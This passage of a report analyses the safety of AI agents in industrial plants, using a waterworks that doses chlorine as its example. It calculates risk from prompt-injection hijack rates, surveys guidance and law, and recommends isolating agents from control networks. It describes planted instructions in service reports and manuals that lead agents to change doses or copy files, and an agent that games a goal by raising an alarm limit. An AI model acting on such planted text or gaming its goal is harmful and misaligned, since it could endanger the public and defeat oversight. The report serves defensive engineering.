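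According to Risktec, hazardous industries generally treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most a worker should tolerate, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. They consider 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a criterion of 1 in 100,000 for existing facilities in the Netherlands and 1 in a million for new ones. Kenexis notes that the United States has no official figure and leaves the decision to operating companies.

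Assume a target of one serious overdose in 100,000 years for the example waterworks. If that overdose were certain to kill one particular resident, the resident's yearly risk from it would be 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the maximum and ten times the broadly acceptable level. The target is not especially strict, because a waterworks can harm its customers in other ways, and each adds to the same resident's risk.

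### A worked calculation

Every input below is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Determined campaigns against the agent | 1 a year | Invented |
| Chance that a campaign hijacks the agent | 2% | Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, July benchmark |
| Tolerable frequency of a serious accident | 1 in 100,000 a year | Within the published range |
| Reduction from a person's approval | 10 | Invented |
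| Reduction from limits in the control system | 10 | The most that IEC 61511 allows |
| Reduction from a SIL 2 safety function | 100 | Weak end of the SIL 2 band |

The 2% figure is a favorable choice. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relays the July results, in which Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, had a rate of 16.5%.

If every hijack led to an accident, the works would expect 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years. The target is 0.00001 a year. The other layers must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of:

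0.02 ÷ 0.00001 = 2,000

When layers are independent, their reductions multiply. Approval, control-system limits and the safety function together give a reduction factor of 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000, which is enough.

| Layers in place | Combined reduction | Accidents a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10,000 | 2 in a million | One fifth of it |
| No approval | 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 | Twice over |
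| No safety function | 100 | 2 in 10,000 | 20 times over |
| None | 1 | 2 in 100 | 2,000 times over |
| None, but a model ten times harder to hijack | 1 | 2 in 1,000 | 200 times over |

A model with a 0.2% hijack rate per campaign would be a remarkable achievement, but without other layers of protection it would still miss the target by a factor of 200. The SIL 2 function is ordinary engineering that plants have bought for decades, and it reduces the risk ten times as much as that improvement in the model would.

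How much exploitability the plant could tolerate depends on the inputs. It is cautious to assume that every hijack ends in harm, and the results from PLCBench suggest that the true figure might be nearer half. But five campaigns a year instead of one would use up the whole allowance, even with all three layers. The plant could do without approval if the target were 1 in 10,000, but even all three layers would fall short of a target of 1 in a million.

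The choice of model also matters, but less than the layers do. With the 20% rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, the works would need a 20,000-fold reduction. Kenexis notes that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has special provisions for reductions of 10,000-fold or more. In the first edition, the guidance for designers whose analysis indicated SIL 4 was already to consider changing the process or adding layers instead.

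### How much credit the standard allows

IEC 61511 restricts how much risk reduction an operator can claim for limits inside an ordinary control system, such as a maximum setpoint. The first edition required a risk reduction factor "below 10", while the current wording, according to Kenexis, allows a factor of 10 or less. The value of 10 used in the calculation is therefore the maximum, and the operator must document and test the limits to claim it. To claim more, the operator would have to design the control system to the same standard as a safety system.

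A bigger problem comes from a less familiar clause, which allows no more than two items in any one accident scenario to depend on the control system and counts the event that starts the scenario as one of them. If the agent works inside the control system, the limits sit in the PLC and the operator approves changes on the control-system screen, then three items depend on it. The works may then count the limits or the approval but not both, so the combined reduction falls to 1,000 and the result is twice the target. To count both, the works has to take the approval out of the control system. An engineer who measures the tank strength and signs a paper form would qualify if the measurement doesn't come from the control-system screens.

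The committee was worried about protections sharing components. Marszal studied this with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace which component failures combine to cause an accident. Marszal found that two protections with separate sensors, wiring and outputs can share a processor and still reach a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000, because the shared processor becomes the weak point.

The standard also doesn't let an engineer assume that the control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis considers this limit pessimistic for hardware but defends it because people change control loops with little oversight. If an engineer treated an agent as part of the control system, the lowest rate they could assume would be 0.088 dangerous events a year, more than four times the 0.02 in the calculation. At that rate, all three layers together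 would be only just enough, reducing the frequency to about 9 in a million a year.

These clauses give no value for a person who approves an agent's proposals. In the attack with the false service report, the engineer's approval did not reduce the risk, and the 20% cap on the chlorine correction hardly justifies a factor of 10 either. Against that attack, the works had only one effective layer, the safety function, and its risk was 2 in 10,000 a year.

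### When one hijack defeats two layers

Multiplication also assumes that an attacker who gets past one layer is no closer to getting past the next. Suppose engineers load the safety system's logic from the same workstation as the PLC's, and that one successful hijack in ten gives the attacker control of both. In those cases the safety function always fails. In the rest it fails 1% of the time. Its overall probability of failure is:

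0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The safety function that the works assumed would cut risk by a factor of 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 9. Even with approval and control limits intact, the estimated frequency is 2.2 in 100,000 a year, more than twice the target. The example works stays within its target only if fewer than about 4% of hijacks also disable the safety function. *Cyber LOPA* is consistent with this, since its results are more sensitive to direct attacks on the safety system than to attacks that arrive through the control system.

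A mechanical device avoids the problem. Nobody can reprogram a spring-loaded relief valve by email.

### The argument against relying on the agent

The numbers support a more general argument, which doesn't depend on any one of them:

1. Nobody can show that an agent is immune to hijacking.
2. Attackers can repeat their attempts and adapt them.
3. Some of the harm a plant can do is severe and irreversible.
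4. People tolerate harm of that kind only at very low frequencies.

An agent therefore must not hold any position where hijacking it is enough, alone, to cause serious harm.

The argument requires only that no one has proved an agent immune to prompt injection, and no one has. Schneier goes further and writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader replied, perhaps correctly, that the paper Schneier cited dealt with jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says only that the attacks may never be fully preventable.

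Testing can't prove that the hijack rate is low enough. With one campaign a year and no other layers of protection, the works could accept a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per campaign. By the rule of three, a tester would have to run about 300,000 independent campaigns without a single success to confirm that rate. That is more than the total number of individual attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

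Under this conclusion, plants can still use agents, but only in some positions. An agent that drafts shift reports can mislead an operator, but an accident would also require the operator to act on the report and the safety system to fail. An agent that can rewrite both the PLC logic and the safety logic could cause an accident by itself. The case for the restriction would weaken if someone built a model with a provable boundary between instructions and data, though the agent could still act on a false number in a genuine document.

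Marszal and McGlone's method for security reviews is a practical way to find the forbidden positions. Reviewers go through each scenario in the plant's existing hazard study. They mark the cause if an attacker could trigger it and each safeguard if an attacker could disable it. A scenario with every item marked needs either a safeguard that no computer can override or a higher security level. For agents, the reviewers could repeat the exercise and mark whatever a hijacked agent could trigger or disable, including through files that someone else loads. In the service-report attack, they would mark the cause, the approval and the cap. If the same workstation also loads the safety logic, they would have to mark every item.

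### People can be deceived too

One could object that attackers can fool staff too. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance points out that an insider introduced Stuxnet, malware built to damage industrial equipment, and may have done so unknowingly. If plants accept engineers who can be fooled, it seems inconsistent to reject agents for the same weakness.

Plants are designed to tolerate mistakes by staff. A safety system can cut off a pump, for example, whatever the operator believes about the tank. Restricting agents extends a principle that already applies to people. If one deceived engineer could cause a disaster alone, the plant has a fault to correct whether or not it buys an agent.

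Copies of the same agent can also fail together, because text that manipulates one is likely to manipulate the others. An attacker can test the text on another copy of the agent first, but has no such way to rehearse deceiving a particular engineer. A hundred engineers would not all believe the same letter, and an engineer can also phone the contractor to check it.

A good agent may be harder to fool than a tired person. No published test appears to compare how often the same false documents fool control engineers and agents. If agents were fooled less often, a plant would have reason to let them check documents, but it would need other layers of protection even if they failed only 2% of the time.

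### Existing control systems are already weak

Many PLCs accept commands from anyone who can reach them, so an attacker could set a pump's rate with one unauthenticated message instead of hijacking an agent. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that internet-exposed equipment, weak passwords and poorly separated networks remain central concerns.

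For some plants this is a sound point about priorities. Suppose an exposed PLC creates a 10 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and an agent with too few layers adds another 2 in 10,000. Taking the PLC off the internet would cut the total risk by 83%, compared with 17% for removing the agent, so the plant should start with the PLC.

But weak equipment also probably offers less protection when an agent goes wrong. The agent also adds a route for attack that fixing the old faults would not close, since planted text can arrive by email even at a plant with strong passwords and no exposed equipment.

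Weak security has so far caused less physical damage than one might expect. Marszal and McGlone wrote in 2019 that most process plants had done little to secure their control systems, yet known attacks had caused minimal physical damage. They credit safeguards, many of which predate the computer, that process engineers had installed against ordinary failures. Relief valves, mechanical overspeed trips and check valves work the same way whether a fault or an attacker caused the dangerous condition, so compromising a computer was usually not enough to damage a plant. Their account predates the attacks in Poland and the arrival of capable AI models. One security executive told Alspach that studying an obscure system might now take an attacker "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", so obscurity offers less protection than it did.

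### Refusing agents has costs

An agent might also prevent accidents. CISA lists early detection of equipment trouble, better-timed maintenance and support for operators' decisions among the uses of AI in OT, although it assigns the first two mainly to predictive models rather than language models. A plant that uses none of these may miss a failing analyser that AI would have caught. But CISA also warns that false alarms can distract operators and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant manually.

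An agent with no other layers of protection would cause one serious accident in 50 years. It could not prevent enough accidents to make up for that, because a plant that already meets its target has only one in 100,000 years. With all three layers, the agent would add 2 accidents in a million years, which it would offset by preventing a fifth of the 10 that would otherwise happen in that time. That is plausible for a tool that notices failing equipment, though nobody has measured it.

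Careful approval of every change at the works would cost more than its safety benefit seems to justify. Dropping approval would add 1.8 accidents per 100,000 years. If each killed ten people, that would be 0.00018 deaths a year. HSE's guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 money, so approval is worth roughly £300 a year. Even if the operator had to spend up to ten times the benefit, a factor HSE mentions as a possible ceiling, the limit would be £3,000 a year, or perhaps an hour of an engineer's time each week.

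HSE would not accept this calculation alone. It expects good practice whatever the risk estimate, and it counts clean-up costs, lost assets and higher insurance premiums as well as deaths. Still, the calculation shows that approval by a person is an expensive layer, and its factor of 10 is a guess. The works could replace it with something cheaper, such as software that rejects any tank strength that differs from the latest laboratory result. Under this argument, the plant needs enough independent protection, but a person does not have to provide it.

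### Some defences must act faster than people

An operator facing a screen of alarms could spend 16 minutes working out what was happening, and Booz Allen's models took little longer to reach the control network. On this view, a plant needs to let at least its defensive agent act alone.

The best recent example is a reinforcement-learning agent, not a language model. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained it to defend an emulated plant with two water tanks, two PLCs and three supervisory computers. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address. This shuts the intruder out but can interrupt production.

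Le and Stadler shaped the defender's behaviour with penalties. It loses 10 points for every 30-second step that a tank remains tampered with, 3 for resetting a tank and 2 for resetting a computer. Resetting a tank is worthwhile within one step when the defender puts the chance of tampering above 30%, because at 30% the expected loss from leaving the tank alone for that step is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, the same as the penalty for a reset. If the defender's estimates are accurate, seven out of ten resets made at that threshold would interrupt a healthy process.

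The best version performed almost as well as one that could see the intruder's every action, in 20 test runs against each of three styles of attack. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that its estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently. Le and Stadler did not test other plants or other types of attack, and they left operational safety for future work, which is a large omission for a system that reboots running equipment.

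This defender takes only numbers as input, so planted text can't hijack it. But an intruder who can make harmless packets resemble an attack could perhaps trick it into resetting both tanks at a time the intruder chooses. A language model in the same job would also be vulnerable to planted text, because it reads logs that outsiders can write to.

Speed therefore doesn't exempt a defensive agent from the restriction, but it affects which actions the agent should have. It makes sense to let the agent cut the link between the office network and the control network, since the example works can dose water without that link and an unnecessary cut is mostly an inconvenience. Resetting the dosing PLC is a poor choice because nobody has established what the pump does while the PLC restarts. The defender can take 32 steps in sixteen minutes, so it has time to cut the link at once and ask an operator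 about the reset. A defender that acts every 30 seconds is too slow where damage takes seconds, as in a turbine, so protection there has to come from a safety instrumented system or a mechanical trip.

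## What governments and regulators ask of operators

Two sets of government guidance deal directly with AI agents in critical infrastructure, but both are voluntary. The laws that bind operators mostly cover these agents indirectly. Neither the guidance nor the main American and European laws set a numerical limit on exploitability, so the example waterworks would have to choose its own.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

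The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 gives operators four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies give their firmest advice in a table of risks, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because a model can produce a plausible but false answer. That advice applies even without an attack. The agencies mention prompt injection only once, as an example of a security risk specific to AI.

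Choosing a chlorine dose probably counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, and their examples of OT that can harm people include systems that deliver chemicals.

The advice on control is looser. The agencies say operators should "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and the time a model takes to respond. But they also anticipate AI that updates control logic, and for that case they suggest safety thresholds, readings from a second sensor or points where a person can intervene. An operator could take this as permission to let an agent change the dosing logic, although the sentence on safety decisions suggests otherwise.

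The agencies include a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures. The assessment sets numerical targets, such as 25% less downtime, and an 80% limit on the network bandwidth used for data collection. It gives no figure for how often an attacker could manipulate the AI, and the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, but leave the values up to each operator.

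Some of the advice is for operators to negotiate purchasing contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features, list the software components, report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator turn the features off. This is sensible, but a single waterworks has little bargaining power over a company the size of Siemens or Honeywell.

The document creates no duties, and its disclaimer describes all actions taken under it as voluntary. It could still matter after an accident, if a court or an insurer asks why the operator ignored published advice.

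### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

ASD's ACSC and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners published stricter guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies say organisations should use AI agents "only" for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to critical systems. They sort the risks into five categories. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to the waterworks.

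| Risk category | What can go wrong | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | The maintenance agent can also move setpoints |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | Software checks the agent's permissions once, at start-up, and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to reduce chlorine alarms raises the alarm limit |
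| Structural | Errors or attacks spread through connected agents and tools | A false tank strength passes from the maintenance agent to the coding agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | The log shows only that an authorised account changed the dose |

The agencies list prompt injection under behaviour, but the attack with the false service report involves at least three of the categories. It manipulates one agent, spreads to another and leaves a log that looks normal. An operator who assigned each category to a different department could miss the attack as a whole.

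The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This leaves room for disagreement about coding agents, because the files they write do nothing until an engineer loads them. A cautious operator would classify the task by the worst thing the file could do once loaded.

The May guidance covers agents in IT environments, although the agencies also address it to critical infrastructure operators. For governance in OT, it refers readers to the December document. CISA helped write both documents, but they lead to different conclusions about an AI agent that controls a town's chlorine dosing. The December guidance might allow such an agent with a person in the loop, but it is hard to see how the task could count as low-risk under the May guidance.

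The May document is also advisory, with a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice. The agencies call strong governance and human oversight "essential prerequisites" for using agents, but the guidance sets no penalty for operators who use agents without them.

A US guide from April 2026 covers zero trust in OT. Under zero trust, a system checks identity and permission for each request, wherever on the network it comes from. This would help against an intruder on the network, but less against a hijacked agent, which passes both checks. ASD's ACSC also recommends zero trust for agents. It recommends giving them the narrowest possible permissions as well, which would limit what a hijacked agent could do.

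CISA also refers operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. That framework is voluntary, and a NIST profile for critical infrastructure would be too, because NIST doesn't regulate operators.

### Binding rules for American power and nuclear plants

The best-known binding rules for OT in North America are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Fines there can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

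The standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can change the output of a large generator would probably be covered, but one that drafts control code for an engineer to load next week probably would not, even if the controller that receives the code is covered. The grid owner would have to authorise the new software on the controller, but the standards wouldn't require anyone to test whether planted text could hijack the agent that wrote it.

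The requirements also depend on the size of the site. Large control centres and power stations face the most, while wind and solar farms like those attacked in Poland would mostly face the lightest or none. An attacker who hijacked the same agent at many small farms could therefore affect a lot of generating capacity without attacking any site covered by the stricter rules.

At more important sites, the standards require background checks and security training for people with electronic access. These requirements apply to people, so an agent with the same access doesn't have to pass an equivalent check. ASD's ACSC says more generally that governance designed for humans doesn't always work for agents.

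The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a stricter duty for nuclear plants, which must provide "high assurance" that computers serving safety, security and emergency functions are adequately protected against cyberattack. A plant would struggle to give that assurance if an agent could change one of these systems.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI, which includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission says a failure of these systems could endanger lives, and gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

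These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU published the amendment nine days before the original date, which Garrigues, a law firm, calls the very last minute.

The category is also narrower than it first appears. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it a "narrow gateway" because an AI system must meet several conditions at once. According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, the test in the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure by reducing, preventing, controlling or mitigating risks of physical harm. AI used for cybersecurity does not count. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities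 are likely to follow them.

The classification depends on what the maker intends the system to do, including what its advertising suggests, so similar agents that pose the same risk could be classified differently. Suppose one maker sells a dosing agent to keep chlorine at a safe level, and another sells a similar agent to save chemicals. The first looks like a safety component, while the second looks like an optimisation tool, and the guidelines separate optimisation from safety when they discuss AI in products. But an attacker who hijacked either agent could cause the same overdose. A regulator who wanted to include both could point to the Act's definition of a safety component, which also covers parts whose failure endangers people's health.

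A maker can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a disclaimer if its advertising encourages high-risk uses. Human approval doesn't change the classification either, although the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The Act makes narrow exceptions, such as for an AI system that performs only a preparatory task. An agent that gathers readings for an operator might qualify, but one that changes a setpoint would not.

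A waterworks could also take on the heavier duties of a provider, because the Act treats anyone who gives a general-purpose AI system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider. An engineer who connects a general assistant to the chlorine setpoint, perhaps with a package like the one for Ignition, could make the waterworks a provider without management knowing.

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resilience against outsiders who try to alter their output, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. Technical standards could make this requirement more precise, and makers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality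 management, only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

An agent on the market before December 2027 may get more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified this grace period. Under the Act, the grace period ends when the system's design changes significantly. An AI agent could lose it quickly, since developers now replace models every few months, though it's unclear whether a new model would always count as a significant change.

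Different rules apply if the agent comes built into a machine, such as a dosing unit. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment exempted products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation from direct application of the AI Act. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through the machinery rules.

### Other EU cybersecurity law

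Two broader EU laws reach further than the AI Act because they don't depend on whether an agent is a safety component.

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that each member state puts into national law, applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, drinking water and wastewater. They must manage risks to all the computer systems they use to provide their services, which would include an AI agent. Senior managers must approve the measures for doing so and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

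NIS2 also requires operators to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. A hijacked agent's log entries look normal, so an operator may not notice the hijack for weeks. The usefulness of these deadlines therefore depends on how well operators can tell a hijack from a mistake.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also meet security requirements, including a ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. An agent sold purely as a cloud service may fall outside this law.

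It's unclear whether an agent's susceptibility to prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability. A strict reading of the rule could keep every current agent off the market, since none has been proven immune. Authorities are more likely to expect makers to assess and reduce the risk, and to fix specific flaws such as a missing check on plugins.

### If the waterworks lets an agent change the dose

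Suppose the example waterworks serves 60,000 people and has 80 employees. It wants an operations agent to adjust the chlorine setpoint within fixed limits without waiting for approval. The agent is stand-alone software from an outside supplier, which sells it as a way to keep chlorine at a safe level.

| Place | Rule | Does it apply? | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | NIS2 | Yes, through national law | The works includes the agent in its risk management and reports serious incidents |
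| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably, from 2 December 2027 | Trained staff oversee the agent, and the works monitors it and keeps its logs |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act | To the supplier | The supplier reports exploited flaws now and meets security requirements from December 2027 |
| US | America's Water Infrastructure Act | Yes | The works considers the agent when it next reviews its risks |
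| US | State rules on certified operators | Yes | A certified person may have to make the dosing decision |
| US | CIP standards | No | They cover the electricity grid |
| Both | December 2025 and May 2026 guidance | Voluntary | Followed closely, it rules out this use |

In the EU, the works could start using the agent today. NIS2 would require the works to show that it had managed the risk, but no rule in the table forbids an agent from changing the dose without approval. The AI Act will require people who can oversee the agent and intervene, but they need not approve each change in advance.

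In the United States, America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computer systems. They must review the assessment every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. The last deadline for a works of this size was 31 December 2025, so if it installed the agent in 2026, it might not have to certify another review until the end of 2030. The law doesn't require specific security measures.

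EPA's 1999 guidelines for state certification programmes may restrict the agent more, because they call for certified staff to make the process decisions that affect public health. Only people can hold the certificate, so a state could reasonably conclude that an agent can't change a chlorine dose alone. The waterworks could answer that a certified operator had set the agent's limits. The guidelines can't have been written with this case in mind, so the waterworks should ask its state regulator before switching the agent on.

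In March 2023 EPA tried to go further by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states, supported by two water industry associations, challenged the requirement in court. The court suspended it, and EPA withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules. New Jersey, for example, requires water utilities to have a cybersecurity programme.

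### The argument over binding limits

Supporters of binding rules can point to the poor results of voluntary advice. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, and some had default passwords or none. Security agencies have warned against these weaknesses for years. If utilities haven't acted on advice about passwords, there's little reason to expect them to follow more demanding advice about AI agents.

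In October 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA for a directive setting mandatory basic security requirements for equipment that federal agencies own. The directive would cover a lot of equipment, since federal civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, including laboratories, hospitals and ports of entry, but it would not cover a town's waterworks.

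A month later, on 17 November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition published a larger set of requests. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from industry, government and the security field. The recommendations aim to strengthen basic cybersecurity, help plants use AI for defence and keep services running during disruption. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that they include stronger secure-by-design requirements for products, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and better funding for operators that can't afford security.

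Some of the coalition's members sell OT security products and would benefit from much of this spending. The coalition is mainly concerned about attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from attackers who hijack a plant's own agent. Better passwords and networks would help with both. But using more AI to defend OT, as the coalition requests, would also add agents that someone could hijack, so government support for it should come with limits on what those agents may do.

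The coalition also cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This matters for agents because CISA advises operators to keep a way back to manual control or traditional automation. At the example works, the PLC would keep dosing if someone switched the agent off. A plant that had replaced its old automation with an agent would need staff to run it manually, which most organisations couldn't do for long.

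John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He argues that standards often ignore the state of real plants, where operators can't easily replace old systems and sometimes can't even isolate them without disrupting an essential service. This is a strong objection to requiring every waterworks to buy new controllers, but a much weaker one to limits on agents, because agents are new and an operator can deny them write access without touching its old equipment.

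ASD's ACSC advises organisations to manage AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, since agents run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same threats. This is good advice for stolen keys, unpatched software and badly separated networks, but it is less complete for an agent that uses valid permissions to follow instructions planted in text it reads. ASD's ACSC also acknowledges that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and CISA notes that international AI standards are mostly written for IT.

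Part of the dispute in Europe is whether the law is already too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act places excessive requirements on high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly gave the EU more time. This criticism is of the Act in general, not its treatment of infrastructure. Others have proposed widening the infrastructure category to cover AI that is integral to a service's reliability and continuity. The Commission noted these proposals in a May 2026 review, according to Addleshaw Goddard, but decided that changing the list then would be premature. A wider category could include the dosing agent sold to save chemicals, which the current draft guidelines might leave out.

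Regulators could forbid operators to deploy an agent anywhere that hijacking it would be enough, by itself, to cause serious harm. An inspector could check this from the agent's permissions, the network drawings and the plant's hazard study, without estimating how easily the model can be fooled. A binding limit on the attack success rate would be harder to enforce, because no practical amount of testing could confirm a low enough rate for an agent with no other protection.

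## Keeping the agent off the control network

The strongest simple protection for a plant is to give the agent a copy of the plant's data and no network route back to the equipment. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then mislead people but can't send a command to a pump. CISA's December 2025 guidance encourages operators to push data out of the OT network to AI systems, so that the AI has no lasting access to that network.

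### The data path at the waterworks

Suppose the example waterworks wants an agent to suggest better chlorine setpoints. It could use an arrangement from NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which British, American and other agencies published in January 2026:

1. **Historian.** The plant's historian collects flow, pump and chlorine readings, as it did before the works had an agent.
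2. **One-way transfer.** Once a minute, a program on the plant side sends out the new readings. No computer on the office side can open a connection inwards.
3. **Staging buffer.** A second historian, on a separate network between the plant and the office, stores the copy.
4. **Agent.** The agent runs on the office side and queries the second historian through its own account. It finds that chlorine drops to 0.9 milligrams per litre on warm afternoons.
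5. **Written recommendation.** The agent sends the shift operator a note that suggests a setpoint of 1.1 from noon to six and lists the readings behind it.
6. **Human.** The operator compares those readings with the operator screen, tests a water sample and either types in the new setpoint or ignores the note.

An attacker who hijacks the agent in step 4 controls the note in step 5 and nothing further down. The one-minute delay hardly affects an agent that looks for patterns over weeks. But the agent can't request a fresh diagnosis from the PLC or test its own suggestion.

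### Zones, conduits and the buffer network

Under IEC 62443, the works groups its equipment into zones, lists every conduit it needs between them, and blocks all other paths. The setpoint agent needs one conduit to carry readings out of the plant, one to carry its queries to the second historian, and one to carry its notes to the operator.

The agent should have its own network zone. In the general office zone, a hijacked agent could also try to reach file servers and engineers' laptops. Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* describes a hypothetical maintenance agent that reads a manual containing hidden instructions to find engineering workstations and copy their files. The agent tries to obey but fails because its zone has no route to any workstation. Zentera sells this kind of separation, but its reasoning holds, because an attacker who persuades an agent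 to misuse its permissions still can't make it use a connection that doesn't exist.

NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels of the Purdue model, so a level 4 computer can't contact a PLC directly. An intruder may still move down one level at a time. A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), makes this harder because office and plant computers each connect to servers in the buffer and never to each other.

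Some connections have to go inwards, such as when a supplier's engineer repairs a controller remotely. These should pass through a broker, an intermediary in the buffer that accepts a request from one side and makes its own request to the other. For people, the usual broker is a jump host, which CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes as a hardened computer that is the only entry point for remote access. It should require a second login factor, and staff should patch it regularly and monitor it continuously.

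The agent should have no account on the jump host, but an AI assistant on an engineer's laptop could still reach the control network through the engineer's session. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) also describes this risk. The second login factor doesn't prevent this, because the engineer has already supplied it. A software update may add such an assistant to the laptop. Zentera notes that in April 2026 Microsoft made agent features the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for eligible Copilot customers. The laptops that log in to the jump host therefore need controls as strict as those on the jump host.

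### Data diodes and firewall rules

The works could enforce the one-way transfer with a firewall rule or with a data diode, but the two give different guarantees.

A firewall rule can let the plant's historian open connections to the second historian in the buffer and block every connection in the other direction. Data still travels both ways, because most network protocols need replies and the firewall lets them in. An attacker who controls the second historian could put malicious data in a reply and exploit a bug in the plant's software. Someone could also change the rule by mistake, or change it for a supplier's visit and forget to change it back.

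A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a transmitter on the plant side to a receiver on the office side, and the receiver has no light source, so it cannot send anything back. No password or configuration error can reverse the flow. The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so diode software typically numbers its messages to let the receiver detect gaps, and may send each one more than once.

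NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction in which data flows. It doesn't check whether the data is true or safe. NCSC calls a diode in each direction, with software on the trusted side to process what comes in, an "anti-pattern". The works would create this arrangement if it added a second diode pointing inwards so that the agent's setpoints reached the PLC automatically. A hijacked agent could then send a setpoint of 2.5 as easily as 1.1.

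The position of the diode also matters. In NIST's example, a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3 protects the controllers and operator screens from anything that happens at higher levels. At the example works, this would cut off the engineering workstation at level 3, so engineers would have to move it below the diode to load programs. A diode between level 3 and the buffer is less disruptive, but an intruder who gets into the workstation some other way can still reach the PLC.

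During an attack, the works could also disconnect every other link and keep the diode running, so managers could still see what the plant was doing.

### Four ways to connect an agent

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could still do | Useful work lost | What the operator must maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported data only | Give false advice; leak what it has read | Live troubleshooting; any action on the plant | The one-way transfer and the second historian |
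| Read access through a broker | Also watch the plant respond to an attack, overload fragile equipment with requests, or attack the broker | Any action on the plant | The broker's updates, accounts, logs and list of permitted requests |
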